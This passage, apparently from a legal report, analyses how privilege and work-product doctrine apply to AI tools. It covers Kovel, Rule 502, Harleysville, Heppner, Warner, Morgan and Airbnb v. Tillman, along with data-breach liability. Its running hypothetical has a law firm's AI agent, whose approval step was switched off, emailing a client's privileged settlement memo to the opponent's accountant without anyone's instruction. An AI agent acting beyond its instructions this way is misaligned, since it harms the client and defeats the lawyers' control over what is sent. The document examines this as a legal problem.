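The accounting firm's duty to tell A would also be looser than a lawyer's. After a breach, the AICPA's code requires members to address the consequences as soon as practicable and to "determine whether to report the breach", for example to the people affected. But when the opponent has A's settlement position, it is hard to see how an accountant could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

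## Court rulings on privilege before AI: helpers, accountants and accidents

Even after client A is told about the memo, a judge would have to decide whether A's former business partner may use it in court. The judge would apply the law of privilege and work-product protection, which courts developed for human helpers and human mistakes. Courts have relaxed the rule that disclosure to an outsider waives privilege, both for disclosures to people who help a lawyer advise the client and for accidental disclosures.

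### Clerks, interpreters and accountants

The leading case on helpers is *United States v. Kovel* (Friendly, 1961). Kovel was a former Internal Revenue agent with accounting skills who worked for a tax law firm. He refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The government argued that a client's communications with an accountant could never be privileged, while Kovel argued that everything a client told him was privileged because he worked for a law firm. Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected both positions.

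Friendly began with secretaries, file clerks and messengers. Lawyers can't practice without them, so their involvement doesn't destroy privilege. An interpreter's involvement doesn't destroy it either, even if the lawyer sends the client to the interpreter alone and gets back only a summary. An accountant can likewise interpret a client's complicated tax story for the lawyer, because accounting is "a foreign language to some lawyers".

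The privilege applies only if the client is speaking in confidence to get legal advice from the lawyer. If the client wants only accounting work, or wants the accountant's own advice, there is no privilege, and a law firm can't create it by hiring accountants who are "operating under their own steam". Friendly conceded that the line might seem arbitrary. A client who takes a problem to her accountant first has no privilege for that conversation, but she may have it if her lawyer hires an accountant and sends her to him. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge because the record didn't show why the client had been dealing with Kovel rather than with a lawyer.

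The same court rejected a similar privilege claim in *United States v. Adlman* (1995). The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Sequa Corporation's books, had written a memo for the company at the request of Monroe Adlman, a lawyer and Sequa's vice president for taxes. Sequa argued that Andersen was helping Adlman give legal advice. The court ruled against Sequa because it had the burden of proof and the evidence also fit a simpler explanation, that Sequa was getting tax advice from its accountants.

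In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), Leval added another limit. A lawyer for Paramount had questioned an investment banker about a proposed deal so that he could advise the company on the tax consequences. The court assumed that these conversations helped the lawyer considerably, but held that they weren't privileged because the banker was supplying facts that Paramount didn't have. An interpreter, by contrast, helps the lawyer understand what the client already knows.

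Courts may also want proof for individual documents. In *David Dunn, as Litigation Trustee for Zohar Litigation Trust-A v. Patriarch Partners* (2025), Bankruptcy Judge Owens considered a privilege claim over 1,462 documents from an accounting firm that had helped lawyers with an IRS audit and had also long been the client's own tax adviser. She found an engagement letter and a general declaration insufficient. She upheld the privilege only after reading a sample of about 5% of the documents, with an explanation of each, and finding the accountants' work necessary and "not merely helpful". McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) reports that most courts no longer compare helpers to interpreters and now ask whether the helper was "nearly indispensable" to the legal advice.

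Under these cases, a communication involving an outside helper is privileged only if it is confidential and made to obtain the lawyer's advice, not the helper's. The lawyer must also need, or nearly need, the helper to understand the client's information or advise on it. The party claiming privilege has to prove all of this.

An AI vendor whose product searches a firm's files resembles a file clerk more than an expert accountant. Courts don't hold it against firms that clerks do filing the lawyers could have done themselves, and the same reasoning should apply to searching files. Confidentiality is the more serious issue, so the vendor's contract and who can read its logs matter a good deal. Privilege is harder to defend when an agent emails strangers for new facts, because those exchanges resemble the conversations with Paramount's banker. Courts began applying these principles to AI tools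 in 2026, in *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

### Why accountants have little privilege of their own

*Kovel* protects an accountant's work only when the accountant is helping a lawyer. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), a restaurant owner had given her accountant her bank statements, payroll records and sales reports every year since 1955. The IRS suspected that she had understated her income and issued a summons to the accountant, who passed the papers to her lawyer. She argued that handing them over would violate her right against self-incrimination. Justice Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, held that it wouldn't, because the summons compelled the accountant and not her. Moving the papers to her lawyer after the summons arrived didn't protect them. Powell also noted that federal law recognized no accountant-client privilege. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing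 that few taxpayers could complete their returns without professional help, so the decision forced them to give up some privacy to get it.

Eleven years later, in *United States v. Arthur Young Company*, the U.S. Supreme Court also refused to shield an auditor's tax accrual workpapers from the IRS. These workpapers estimate how much additional tax a company might owe, and a lower court had created a kind of work-product protection for them. Burger's opinion for the unanimous Court rejected that protection, partly because Congress had given the IRS broad power to demand relevant documents without making an exception for auditors.

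In 1998, Congress created a limited privilege for accountants' tax advice. Section 7525 of the Internal Revenue Code generally protects this advice to the same extent as a lawyer's, but not in criminal matters, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The privilege applies only in tax disputes with the federal government, so a business partner, a divorcing spouse or a securities investor can still demand the advice. Because it goes no further than a lawyer's privilege, it doesn't normally cover the figures a client supplies for a return. Some states have their own accountant privileges, which may apply when state law governs the claim.

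If an accounting firm's agent emails a client's ledger to the client's opponent in a lawsuit, there is therefore often no privilege to lose. The accountant has still breached the duty of confidentiality, but the opponent could probably have obtained the ledger through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A lawyer's agent can do more damage to the client's case because it can give away documents that the opponent could not have demanded.

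### Accidental disclosure and Rule 502

Courts used to disagree about whether accidentally disclosing a privileged document waived the privilege. The explanatory note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502* (2012) describes three approaches. Under the strictest, any disclosure waived the privilege, no matter how careful the holder had been. Under the most lenient, only an intentional disclosure did. Most courts took a middle course and found waiver if the holder had been careless and had not promptly asked for the document back.

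In 2008 Congress adopted the middle approach in Rule 502(b). A disclosure doesn't waive privilege if it was inadvertent and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A court may consider how many documents the holder had to review and how much time it had. Under the rule's explanatory note, using advanced software to screen for privileged documents may count as a reasonable step. The holder doesn't have to recheck everything after producing it, but must follow up on obvious signs of a mistake. An inadvertent disclosure can't waive privilege for undisclosed documents on the same subject.

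*Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* limits Rule 502 to disclosures "made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency". The rule doesn't define "federal proceeding", according to an outline from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2010), though one court has read the phrase to include any conduct "taking place within the context of a federal proceeding". On that reading, an email seeking evidence in a pending federal lawsuit would probably qualify. The same email in a state lawsuit, or during contract negotiations before anyone has sued, would fall under other law.

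State law may be much the same. The version published by the Minnesota Legislature, which took effect in 2019, closely follows the federal rule. But a state may use the strict or the lenient approach, so the same mistake by the same agent could waive one client's privilege but not another's.

Rule 502 also covers only attorney-client privilege and work product. Suppose an accountant's agent answers an IRS request for bank records and attaches the accountant's advice letter by mistake. Although the letter went to a federal agency, the accountant can't simply rely on Rule 502(b), because the explanatory note leaves waiver of other privileges to the common law. The accountant would have to argue that section 7525 extends Rule 502(b)'s protection to the letter.

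A court order can remove much of this uncertainty. Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that disclosures connected with a pending case don't waive privilege, and the order binds every other federal and state court, including in cases with different parties. The order can apply no matter how careless the holder was, and the judge can issue it without the parties' agreement. An agreement without an order binds only the people who signed it. A firm that uses agents in federal litigation should ask for such an order at the start and check that it covers stray emails as well as formal document productions.

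The recipient may have duties too. Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who knows or reasonably should know that a document was sent by mistake must tell the sender. The official comment covers a document accidentally included with something the sender meant to send, which fits the agent's attachment. The rule requires only notice. Other law determines whether the lawyer must return the document and whether the sender has waived privilege. In federal cases, if a party claims privilege over something it produced in discovery, the recipient, once notified, must return, sequester or destroy it and can't use it until the court resolves the claim.

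### A claims file behind a shared link

An AI agent could easily make the same mistake as the human investigator in *Harleysville v. Holding Funeral Home*. A funeral home in Virginia burned down in 2014, and its insurer, Harleysville, concluded that someone had set the fire. The investigator, who worked for Harleysville's parent company, put a surveillance video in an online folder and emailed the link to an insurance-crime bureau. Seven months later he put the whole claims file, including the lawyers' advice, in the same folder and sent the link to Harleysville's lawyers. He didn't realize that it was the same link, or that it still worked.

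The funeral home's lawyers then subpoenaed the bureau's records, found the old email and clicked on the link. They saw documents marked as privileged and called the state bar's ethics hotline for advice. They decided that Harleysville had waived the privilege, and read on without telling its lawyers or asking the court. They also shared the file with the lawyers on both sides of a related criminal case. Harleysville's lawyers learned of the access about four months later, when they found Harleysville's claims file among documents the other side had produced.

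In February 2017 a magistrate judge ruled that Harleysville had waived both protections. According to eDiscovery Law's *Privilege Waived as to Unprotected Information on File Share Site* (2017), she found that Harleysville had failed to take reasonable steps because it shared a folder without a password or similar protection. She compared this to leaving a briefcase on a park bench. She still ordered the funeral home's lawyers to pay costs, because they should have told the other side.

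The district judge reversed the waiver part of that ruling in October. Jones (2017), in *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home, Inc. et al*, reasoned that the link worked like a password. Its 32 random characters allowed about 6.3 × 10^49 combinations, so nobody could have found the folder by chance. He thought a briefcase buried somewhere in a large park was a better comparison. The investigator had also honestly believed that the first link had expired, and Harleysville's lawyers asked for the file back within days of discovering the problem.

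Jones was generous to Harleysville. A long random link protects a folder from strangers who try to guess it, but here the investigator had given the link to an outsider himself. Jones acknowledged that using two separate folders would have prevented the problem. Another judge could reasonably have agreed with the magistrate judge. A firm shouldn't rely on this ruling if its agent reuses old folders and links, particularly if the firm knows about the reuse.

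Jones also made an odd choice of law, applying Virginia law to the privilege and Rule 502(b) only to the work product. The federal rule covers both, and it applies in federal court even when state law governs the underlying claim. The choice made no difference here, because Virginia's test also depends mainly on reasonable precautions and prompt correction.

The funeral home's lawyers stayed on the case, but Jones barred them and their clients from using the privileged material or anything derived from it, and canceled the order to pay costs. He criticized the lawyers for deciding for themselves whether privilege had been waived when they could have asked the court.

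### Work product is harder to waive

Work-product protection is meant only to keep one side's preparation from the other, so showing the material to an outsider doesn't usually waive it, although disclosing privileged material that way would waive privilege. Courts generally find waiver of work-product protection only if the holder discloses the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it substantially more likely that an adversary will get it.

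In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical hadn't waived work-product protection by letting its auditor, Deloitte, see documents about expected tax litigation. Deloitte wasn't Dow's adversary, and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the documents confidential. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, the government also argued that a memo written by Deloitte couldn't be Dow's work product. The court disagreed because the memo might record the thinking of Dow's lawyers.

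Sequa benefited from the same difference after it lost on privilege. In a second *Adlman* decision, in 1998, the appeals court held 2–1 that Andersen's 58-page memo could still qualify as work product, according to Mondaq's *Work Product Privilege*. The federal rule protects material that a party's lawyer, consultant or agent prepares for litigation. An opponent can overcome that protection by showing substantial need and no other way to get the equivalent, although courts give more protection to a lawyer's opinions.

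A firm that sends its trial preparation to an AI vendor under a confidentiality agreement is therefore fairly unlikely to lose work-product protection, even if a court doubts that the vendor meets the *Kovel* test. The vendor has no stake in the lawsuit and no reason to pass anything to the other side.

### Whether client A has lost the protection

The firm's memo to A was privileged before the agent sent it, because it gave A legal advice in confidence. It was also work product, because the associate wrote it for the lawsuit. A had given the firm the tax figures for accounting work on the return, and copying them into a legal memo didn't make the underlying facts privileged, but the associate's analysis of them was privileged.

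Giving the vendor access to the memo probably didn't waive privilege if the vendor's contract requires confidentiality. A promise not to train on the data doesn't establish that the vendor must keep it confidential.

The email is a much bigger problem. The accountant works for the other side, so he isn't a helper of A's lawyer under *Kovel*. For the same reason, the firm can't rely on the usual rule that showing work product to outsiders doesn't forfeit its protection. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection now both depend on the law of accidental disclosure.

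A might argue that the agent couldn't waive the privilege, because it belongs to A and only A can give it up. That is correct if "waive" means making a decision, since software has no authority to surrender a client's rights and neither A nor the lawyers chose to send the memo. The argument should win in a court that follows the lenient approach, but it would fail under the strict approach, where disclosure alone is enough. Under the middle approach, courts consider how careful the holder was, and they usually count the lawyer's carelessness against the client. The agent's actions matter there mainly as evidence of what the firm did or failed to do.

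Virginia law, as Jones applied it, separates inadvertent disclosure from involuntary disclosure, where someone else reveals a document through crime or bad faith and without the holder's consent. Courts are more forgiving of involuntary disclosure, so A could also compare the agent to a thief. But no one here acted in bad faith, and Jones held that whoever sends a document discloses it. The firm's own system sent the memo from the associate's address, using permissions the firm had granted.

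The former partner might argue that the disclosure wasn't inadvertent because the agent selected the memo and attached it on purpose. Some courts have found that a disclosure isn't inadvertent when a party deliberately hands over a document after misjudging whether it was confidential. But the people in those cases knew what they were handing over, and nobody at the firm did, so a court should treat the attachment as an accident.

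A's case is weakest on reasonable precautions. Harleysville's investigator at least believed that he was using a secure link, whereas A's firm had no screening software and had left the approval point switched off. The firm can't blame the pressure of a large document production, since this was one short email. It helps A that only one person received the memo, and a quick response would help too. In *Harleysville*, Jones measured promptness from the day the lawyers discovered the disclosure. The associate may discover this one as soon as she leaves her meeting and looks at her sent mail, but a firm that never checks what its agent sends might not find out for months, and a judge could hold that against it.

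On these facts A could lose the privilege, and the risk is greater than it was for Harleysville. The firm should immediately write to the other side's lawyer, claim both protections and ask for every copy back. If that lawyer then reads or uses the memo without asking the court, a judge may exclude the memo even if the firm was careless. But a court order can't make the accountant forget the lowest sum A would accept, and it would be hard to prove that he never mentioned it to his client.

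## Court rulings on AI tools and privilege

The view that client A's privilege survived the vendor's access to the memo rests on cases about clerks, accountants and auditors. American judges began to rule on AI tools in 2026. Most of these rulings concern people who typed their own questions into a chatbot. The American rulings discussed here all come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other courts, but they show which facts judges consider important.

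### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was the target of the investigation, he used the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on his possible defenses. His lawyers hadn't suggested this. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the government set the documents aside unread until a judge could rule.

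In *United States v. Heppner*, Manhattan federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled for the government from the bench on February 10 and gave his reasons in an opinion on February 17. He found that the documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, of the elements of attorney-client privilege.

The documents weren't communications between a client and a lawyer, because Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim. The documents also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train on both, and disclose the data to third parties, including government regulators. Nor had Heppner used Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer call, since the defense said Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so the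 question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims giving any. He couldn't make the documents privileged afterward by sending them to his lawyers.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and because the documents didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy. The defense conceded that the documents affected that strategy later but didn't reflect it when Heppner created them. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision from the same court, which had protected materials a litigant had prepared without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work.

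The holding covers only documents that a client made with a publicly available AI tool, on his own initiative, in connection with a criminal investigation. Two other passages matter more to law firms.

In the first, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably be said" to have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant can under *Kovel*. This cautious remark was not part of the holding, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

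The second is a footnote, in which Rakoff answers an argument the defense made in passing, that Heppner had typed in information from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. Because Rakoff was answering an argument the defense had made, the footnote carries more weight than the remark about *Kovel*. It should worry lawyers, because a lawyer who pastes a client's privileged memo into the same consumer product shares it with the same company. Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* warns that a lawyer who does this carelessly could lose the case and then a malpractice suit.

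Rakoff held that the documents never qualified as work product, so there was no work-product protection to waive, and the footnote concerns only privilege. Some commentary overstates the ruling's scope. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the decision, describes him as finding that Heppner waived work-product protection as well as privilege.

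Rakoff also suggested from the bench that using the documents at trial could be problematic, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026). A jury found Heppner guilty on all charges in May, Bach reported in *Beneficient founder Brad Heppner convicted in $150M fraud scheme*. An appeal of the conviction could bring the privilege ruling before a higher court.

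### Warner v. Gilbarco

On the day of Rakoff's bench ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a litigant hand over her ChatGPT records. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against Gilbarco and had used ChatGPT to help prepare her filings. Gilbarco asked for everything concerning her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, denied the request first of all because Gilbarco had filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline.

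His other reasons are alternative grounds. He found the records irrelevant, or at best too marginal to justify the demand. He also found that they were work product, a protection that self-represented litigants may claim. He found that she hadn't waived it by using ChatGPT, because doing so neither gave her notes to an adversary nor made that likely. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

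The result didn't depend on that phrase, because even if ChatGPT were a person, sharing Warner's notes with it wouldn't disclose them to Gilbarco or to anyone likely to pass them to Gilbarco. According to ACEDS's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI*, Rakoff took the opposite view from the bench and compared the AI to a "person" for purposes of waiver.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Warner had no lawyer, so Patti didn't need to decide whether she had kept any attorney-client privilege. On work product, he applied a federal rule of civil procedure that covers material prepared by a party as well as the party's representative. That rule doesn't govern criminal cases. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) concludes that neither judge announced a shift in the law, and one could accept both results without contradiction.

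Rakoff and Patti do disagree, though, about whose work the work-product doctrine protects. Rakoff rejected *Shih*, a civil case, because he thinks the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. On that view, a civil litigant who has a lawyer but prepares her own notes with ChatGPT would also get no protection. The civil rule supports the opposite result, and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* calls its wording about as clear as a rule can be. Patti's approach is therefore the better one in civil cases.

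The judges also differ on whether typing something into an AI tool discloses it to an outsider. The answer matters much more for attorney-client privilege than for work product.

### Who used the tool, and for whom

Courts have since reached the same conclusion as Patti in several cases about self-represented litigants, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). Dominguez Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, gave the fullest reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Archie Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination, and the employer wanted to know which AI tool he was using. She held on March 30 that the civil rule can protect a self-represented litigant's work with AI. She distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case and partly because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer. A self-represented litigant is both party and advocate, so the two cannot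 act separately.

She still ordered Morgan to name any tool he had used with the employer's confidential information. He had argued that his choice of software would reveal his strategy, but he hadn't explained how.

In *Assini v Hayward*, a business dispute in New York state court, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for prompts, uploads and answers from a self-represented defendant's accounts. The judge, Fischer (2026), found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and canceled the subpoena on June 4. New York protects material only if someone prepared it solely for litigation. Fischer cited that requirement but didn't apply it to particular chats, and another judge might want to see which ones met it.

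The Texas Business Court had ruled one day earlier, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Auto Capital*. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman treated a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about his own case as work product, which let him keep his thinking private, but ordered him to identify every document produced in the case that he had entered into ChatGPT.

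Testifying experts get much less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental group hired the historian Naomi Oreskes to testify about a fuel terminal. Her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select which documents she would read. He ran the model in a dedicated Microsoft Azure environment rather than a consumer chatbot. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut still upheld an order to disclose the prompts, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The judge reasoned that prompts used to select an expert's reading are part of the basis for her opinions, which the rules of civil procedure require her to disclose.

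The environmental group also had a practical problem, because nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. A firm that lets a testifying expert use its AI agent should expect the other side to ask for the instructions. Complying is harder with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent writes many of its own search queries, which a court might also treat as part of the expert's method.

### Contract terms and the comparison with email

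Heppner used a consumer product, but a business contract would have helped him with only one of Rakoff's three grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that enterprise services satisfy the confidentiality requirement, but that a nonlawyer who consults one still isn't communicating with an attorney or seeking an attorney's advice.

A law firm starts from a stronger position because the associate's memo was already a lawyer's confidential advice to a client before the agent opened it. The firm only needs to keep the privilege that already exists, and the vendor's terms could determine whether it does.

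The main objection to Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality is that it would seem to leave very little electronic communication privileged. Email providers also store messages on their own machines and reserve the right to disclose them to the authorities, yet clients can email their lawyers without losing privilege. Paul, Weiss' *S.D.N.Y. Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* notes that such terms are fairly standard in organizations' privacy policies.

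Dominguez Braswell made a similar point about work product. She asked whether anyone with a Gmail account has given up all confidentiality rights, and cited a federal appeals court decision that people reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a provider. She acknowledged that the decision concerned government searches but thought its principle applied here too. She also thought the case for privacy might be even stronger for AI tools, because companies design them to draw people into revealing sensitive information.

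Rakoff anticipated part of this objection. Some commentators had compared Claude to a cloud-based word processor, and he answered that using a word processor isn't intrinsically privileged either. He was right that software can't make a document privileged. But a lawyer's advice letter doesn't lose its privilege because it was drafted in an online word processor, and his answer doesn't explain why typing the same letter into an AI tool should be different.

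Training may explain why AI conversations and email are treated differently. An email provider needs to store and deliver a message, while the policy in *Heppner* also allowed Anthropic to use conversations to improve its product. The distinction is imperfect, since Google scanned consumer Gmail messages to target advertising until 2017, but it is a better reason for the different treatment than a clause about regulators. Terms of use can matter for email too. Courts have sometimes found that employees lost privilege by writing to their own lawyers on a work account that the employer had said it would monitor.

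The objection therefore succeeds against one part of the opinion, the idea that a vendor's right to disclose data to third parties is enough to defeat confidentiality. Heppner's privilege claim still fails because his chats, unlike an email to a lawyer, weren't communications with a lawyer, and that ground was sufficient by itself. For a firm whose vendor must keep its data confidential and may not train on it, the comparison with email is a good argument that the firm hasn't waived privilege.

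An English tribunal, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber, was stricter about public tools in a 2026 decision on lawyers' misuse of AI. It treated uploading client documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT as putting them in the public domain, which would breach confidentiality and waive privilege. It accepted that closed tools don't carry the same risk. "Public domain" overstates what happens, because strangers can't look up another user's chats, but an English lawyer who ignored the warning would still have little excuse.

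### When access to a folder counts as submission

Judges have been stricter about an opponent's confidential documents than about a litigant's own notes. Dominguez Braswell protected Morgan's AI-assisted work. In the same order, she barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids it to store or use inputs to train its model, forbids disclosure to third parties except where the service can't run without it, and lets the user delete the information on request. Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms.

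She accepted that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A Kansas magistrate judge, Angel Mitchell, had gone further five days earlier in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026) reports that Mitchell approved an order barring open AI tools from discovery material that was otherwise unprotected, over the plaintiffs' objection that this would raise their costs.

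The first of these disputes about an agent's access to files ended on December 2, 2026, in another Kansas case, in which Alan Tillman was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb. The protective order required anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards in writing, including the ability to delete everything from the tool. Tillman did not provide this certification. He kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and let Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, use that folder for tasks in the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers that nothing had been uploaded.

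Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that he had still submitted the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it where his AI tools could not access it. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the documents he had drafted with it.

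The ruling makes sense technically, because a file can stay on someone's hard drive while an agent sends its text to a model on the vendor's servers. It is less clear whether giving an agent access to documents would count as submitting them if the agent never opened them. Wieland had said at a September hearing that giving Codex access to the documents was submitting them. But Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report, so Wieland didn't need to decide a case of unused access.

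Tillman had a business-level account or higher throughout the case, but this didn't help him. He hadn't certified anything, and he admitted that he couldn't verify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems, which most small law firms couldn't verify either.

Wieland was interpreting one order, and either side can still object to the district judge. But her reasoning supports reading California's Senate Bill 574 to cover a lawyer who connects a mailbox to an agent, although the statute refers to "entering" information. Her reasoning also creates a risk for A's firm, whose document store probably holds financial records that the former business partner handed over in the lawsuit. If the court has issued a protective order like the one in Kansas, the firm may have violated it by connecting the agent, even if the agent never sent an email.

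### Orders over AI companies' chat logs

Third parties may seek records that AI vendors hold. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted. The duty to preserve new data ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order didn't cover its enterprise product or customers whose contracts barred the company from retaining their data.

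Another order in that litigation, issued on January 5, 2026, concerned 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs, which National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) describes as likely subject to compelled production. Rakoff quoted this order in *Heppner* for the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

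The order gives only weak support for that conclusion. The copyright owners wanted to study how ChatGPT uses their work, and OpenAI was to remove identifying details before handing over the logs. No one was asking whether a particular user's chat with or about a lawyer was privileged. In *Assini*, the plaintiffs did seek one person's litigation chats, and the judge protected those chats.

Court-compelled disclosure generally doesn't waive privilege if the holder had no chance to object. A client whose lawyer's chats were among the 20 million could therefore still claim privilege against an opponent in another case. Confidentiality is harder to restore, because a chat about A's lawsuit can still reveal the nature of the company, the history of the dispute and the lowest figure A would accept, even with the names removed.

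These orders can also override a vendor's contractual promise to delete data after, say, thirty days, even when the lawsuit has nothing to do with the firm or its clients. A no-retention agreement protects clients better than a deletion schedule because the orders can't reach data the vendor never stored. Agents make such agreements harder to get, because they often need a record of earlier steps to continue a task, and the firm may want that record for its own defense.

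### An agent that discloses on its own initiative

No court appears to have decided whether privilege survives when an AI agent working under a lawyer's direction sends a privileged document to an outsider without being told to. In early 2026, National Law Review described even the simpler case of a client using enterprise AI at their lawyer's direction as unresolved. *Airbnb v. Tillman* involved an agent, but Tillman had no lawyer, and Wieland was deciding whether Tillman had broken a protective order.

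A court would first have to decide whether the agent's notes, summaries and search results were protected. A's memo doesn't raise this question, because the associate wrote it. *Kovel* and Rakoff's remark about directed use both favor protecting the agent's work. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* argues that the lawyer must be "directing every step" to rely on *Kovel*. Agents would almost always fail that test, because they are designed to take steps without direction.

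Privilege probably does not require a lawyer to direct each step an AI agent takes. Judge Rakoff asked only whether counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude. In *Kovel*, Judge Friendly was willing to protect a client's conversation with an interpreter while the lawyer was out of the room. Human helpers often choose their own steps, and courts ask whether they were working for the lawyer on the client's legal problem. A lawyer who gives an agent a defined task in a lawsuit and reviews the result should be able to meet that standard.

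The second question is whether the agent's email waived the memo's protection. *Warner* and *Morgan* offer little support for arguing that it did not, because this agent emailed the memo to the adversary's own accountant. A court would probably apply Rule 502 or its state equivalent, whether the agent counts as a tool or a helper.

To protect the agent's notes, A's firm has to say that the agent was acting for its lawyers and under their direction, but it also has to say that nobody intended the agent's email if it wants to keep the memo privileged. This gives the former partner's lawyer a new argument. The lawyer could call these positions inconsistent and argue that a firm that directed the agent also authorized what the agent sent.

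The argument should fail. A lawyer can direct a paralegal to ask for a missing document without authorizing her to enclose the client's settlement figures, and a judge wouldn't treat her mistake as the client's decision to give up privilege. A firm that had set no limits on its agent would find it harder to make this comparison, because the only evidence of what the firm authorized would be the agent's permissions, and those allowed the email. If the associate had told the agent to send a reminder with no attachments, the log would show both that a lawyer was directing the work and that the agent had gone beyond her instructions.

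## Lawsuits, discipline and insurance after client data leaks

Client A may want the firm to pay for the harm the memo caused, whatever a judge decides about privilege. A client who sues for damages has to prove a loss, and many claims over leaked data fail because the client can't do so.

### What a client has to prove

Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and dissident, hired the law firm Clark Hill in 2016 to help him apply for asylum. According to his complaint, he warned the firm to expect sophisticated cyberattacks, and the firm promised to keep his information off its server but put it there anyway. In September 2017, hackers stole his asylum application and passport number and published them on social media. Both sides assumed the hackers were working with the Chinese government. The firm then dropped him as a client because its lawyers might have to testify about the attack.

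In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2020), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained what Wengui had to prove. For malpractice, he had to show that the defendant was his lawyer, breached a duty of reasonable care, and caused him a loss through that breach. For breach of fiduciary duty, he had to show a relationship of trust, a violation of the duties that come with it, and a resulting injury.

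Fiduciary duty is mainly about loyalty and honesty, rather than the carelessness at issue in most malpractice claims. Boasberg let the fiduciary claim continue largely because the firm had allegedly won Wengui's business by misdescribing how it would protect his data. He also allowed a contract claim, "if just barely". He dismissed the claims about the firm's withdrawal, which in his view had caused no further injury.

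Clark Hill argued that the hack had caused Wengui no actual harm. The firm relied on a case in which a burglar stole a laptop containing customers' Social Security numbers, and D.C.'s highest court held that a greater risk of identity theft was not an injury. Judge Boasberg distinguished that case because these hackers had targeted Wengui and published what they took. But he was deciding only whether Wengui's lawsuit could go forward, so he had to accept the complaint's allegations as true and did not find that the firm had been careless.

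Most victims of data leaks resemble the laptop victims more than Wengui. As Maatman, Donoho and Schaller explain in *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Data Breach Class Action*, the court rejected a patient's suit in January 2025 over a breach that might have exposed her Social Security number, because she hadn't shown an actual injury that she could trace to the breach. Clark Hill, this time as defense counsel, describes winning the dismissal of another Illinois case, over an internal email containing a spreadsheet of employees' personal information. An AI agent could easily send such an email. The plaintiff complained of anxiety, lost privacy and the cost of precautions, but didn't allege that anyone had misused the data.

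Proof of misuse may not be enough either. Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026) describes a Michigan case in which ransomware attackers allegedly published workers' personal information on the dark web. In May, the judge ruled that the workers had standing to sue their former employer, but dismissed their complaint because it didn't adequately connect the employer's conduct to their losses.

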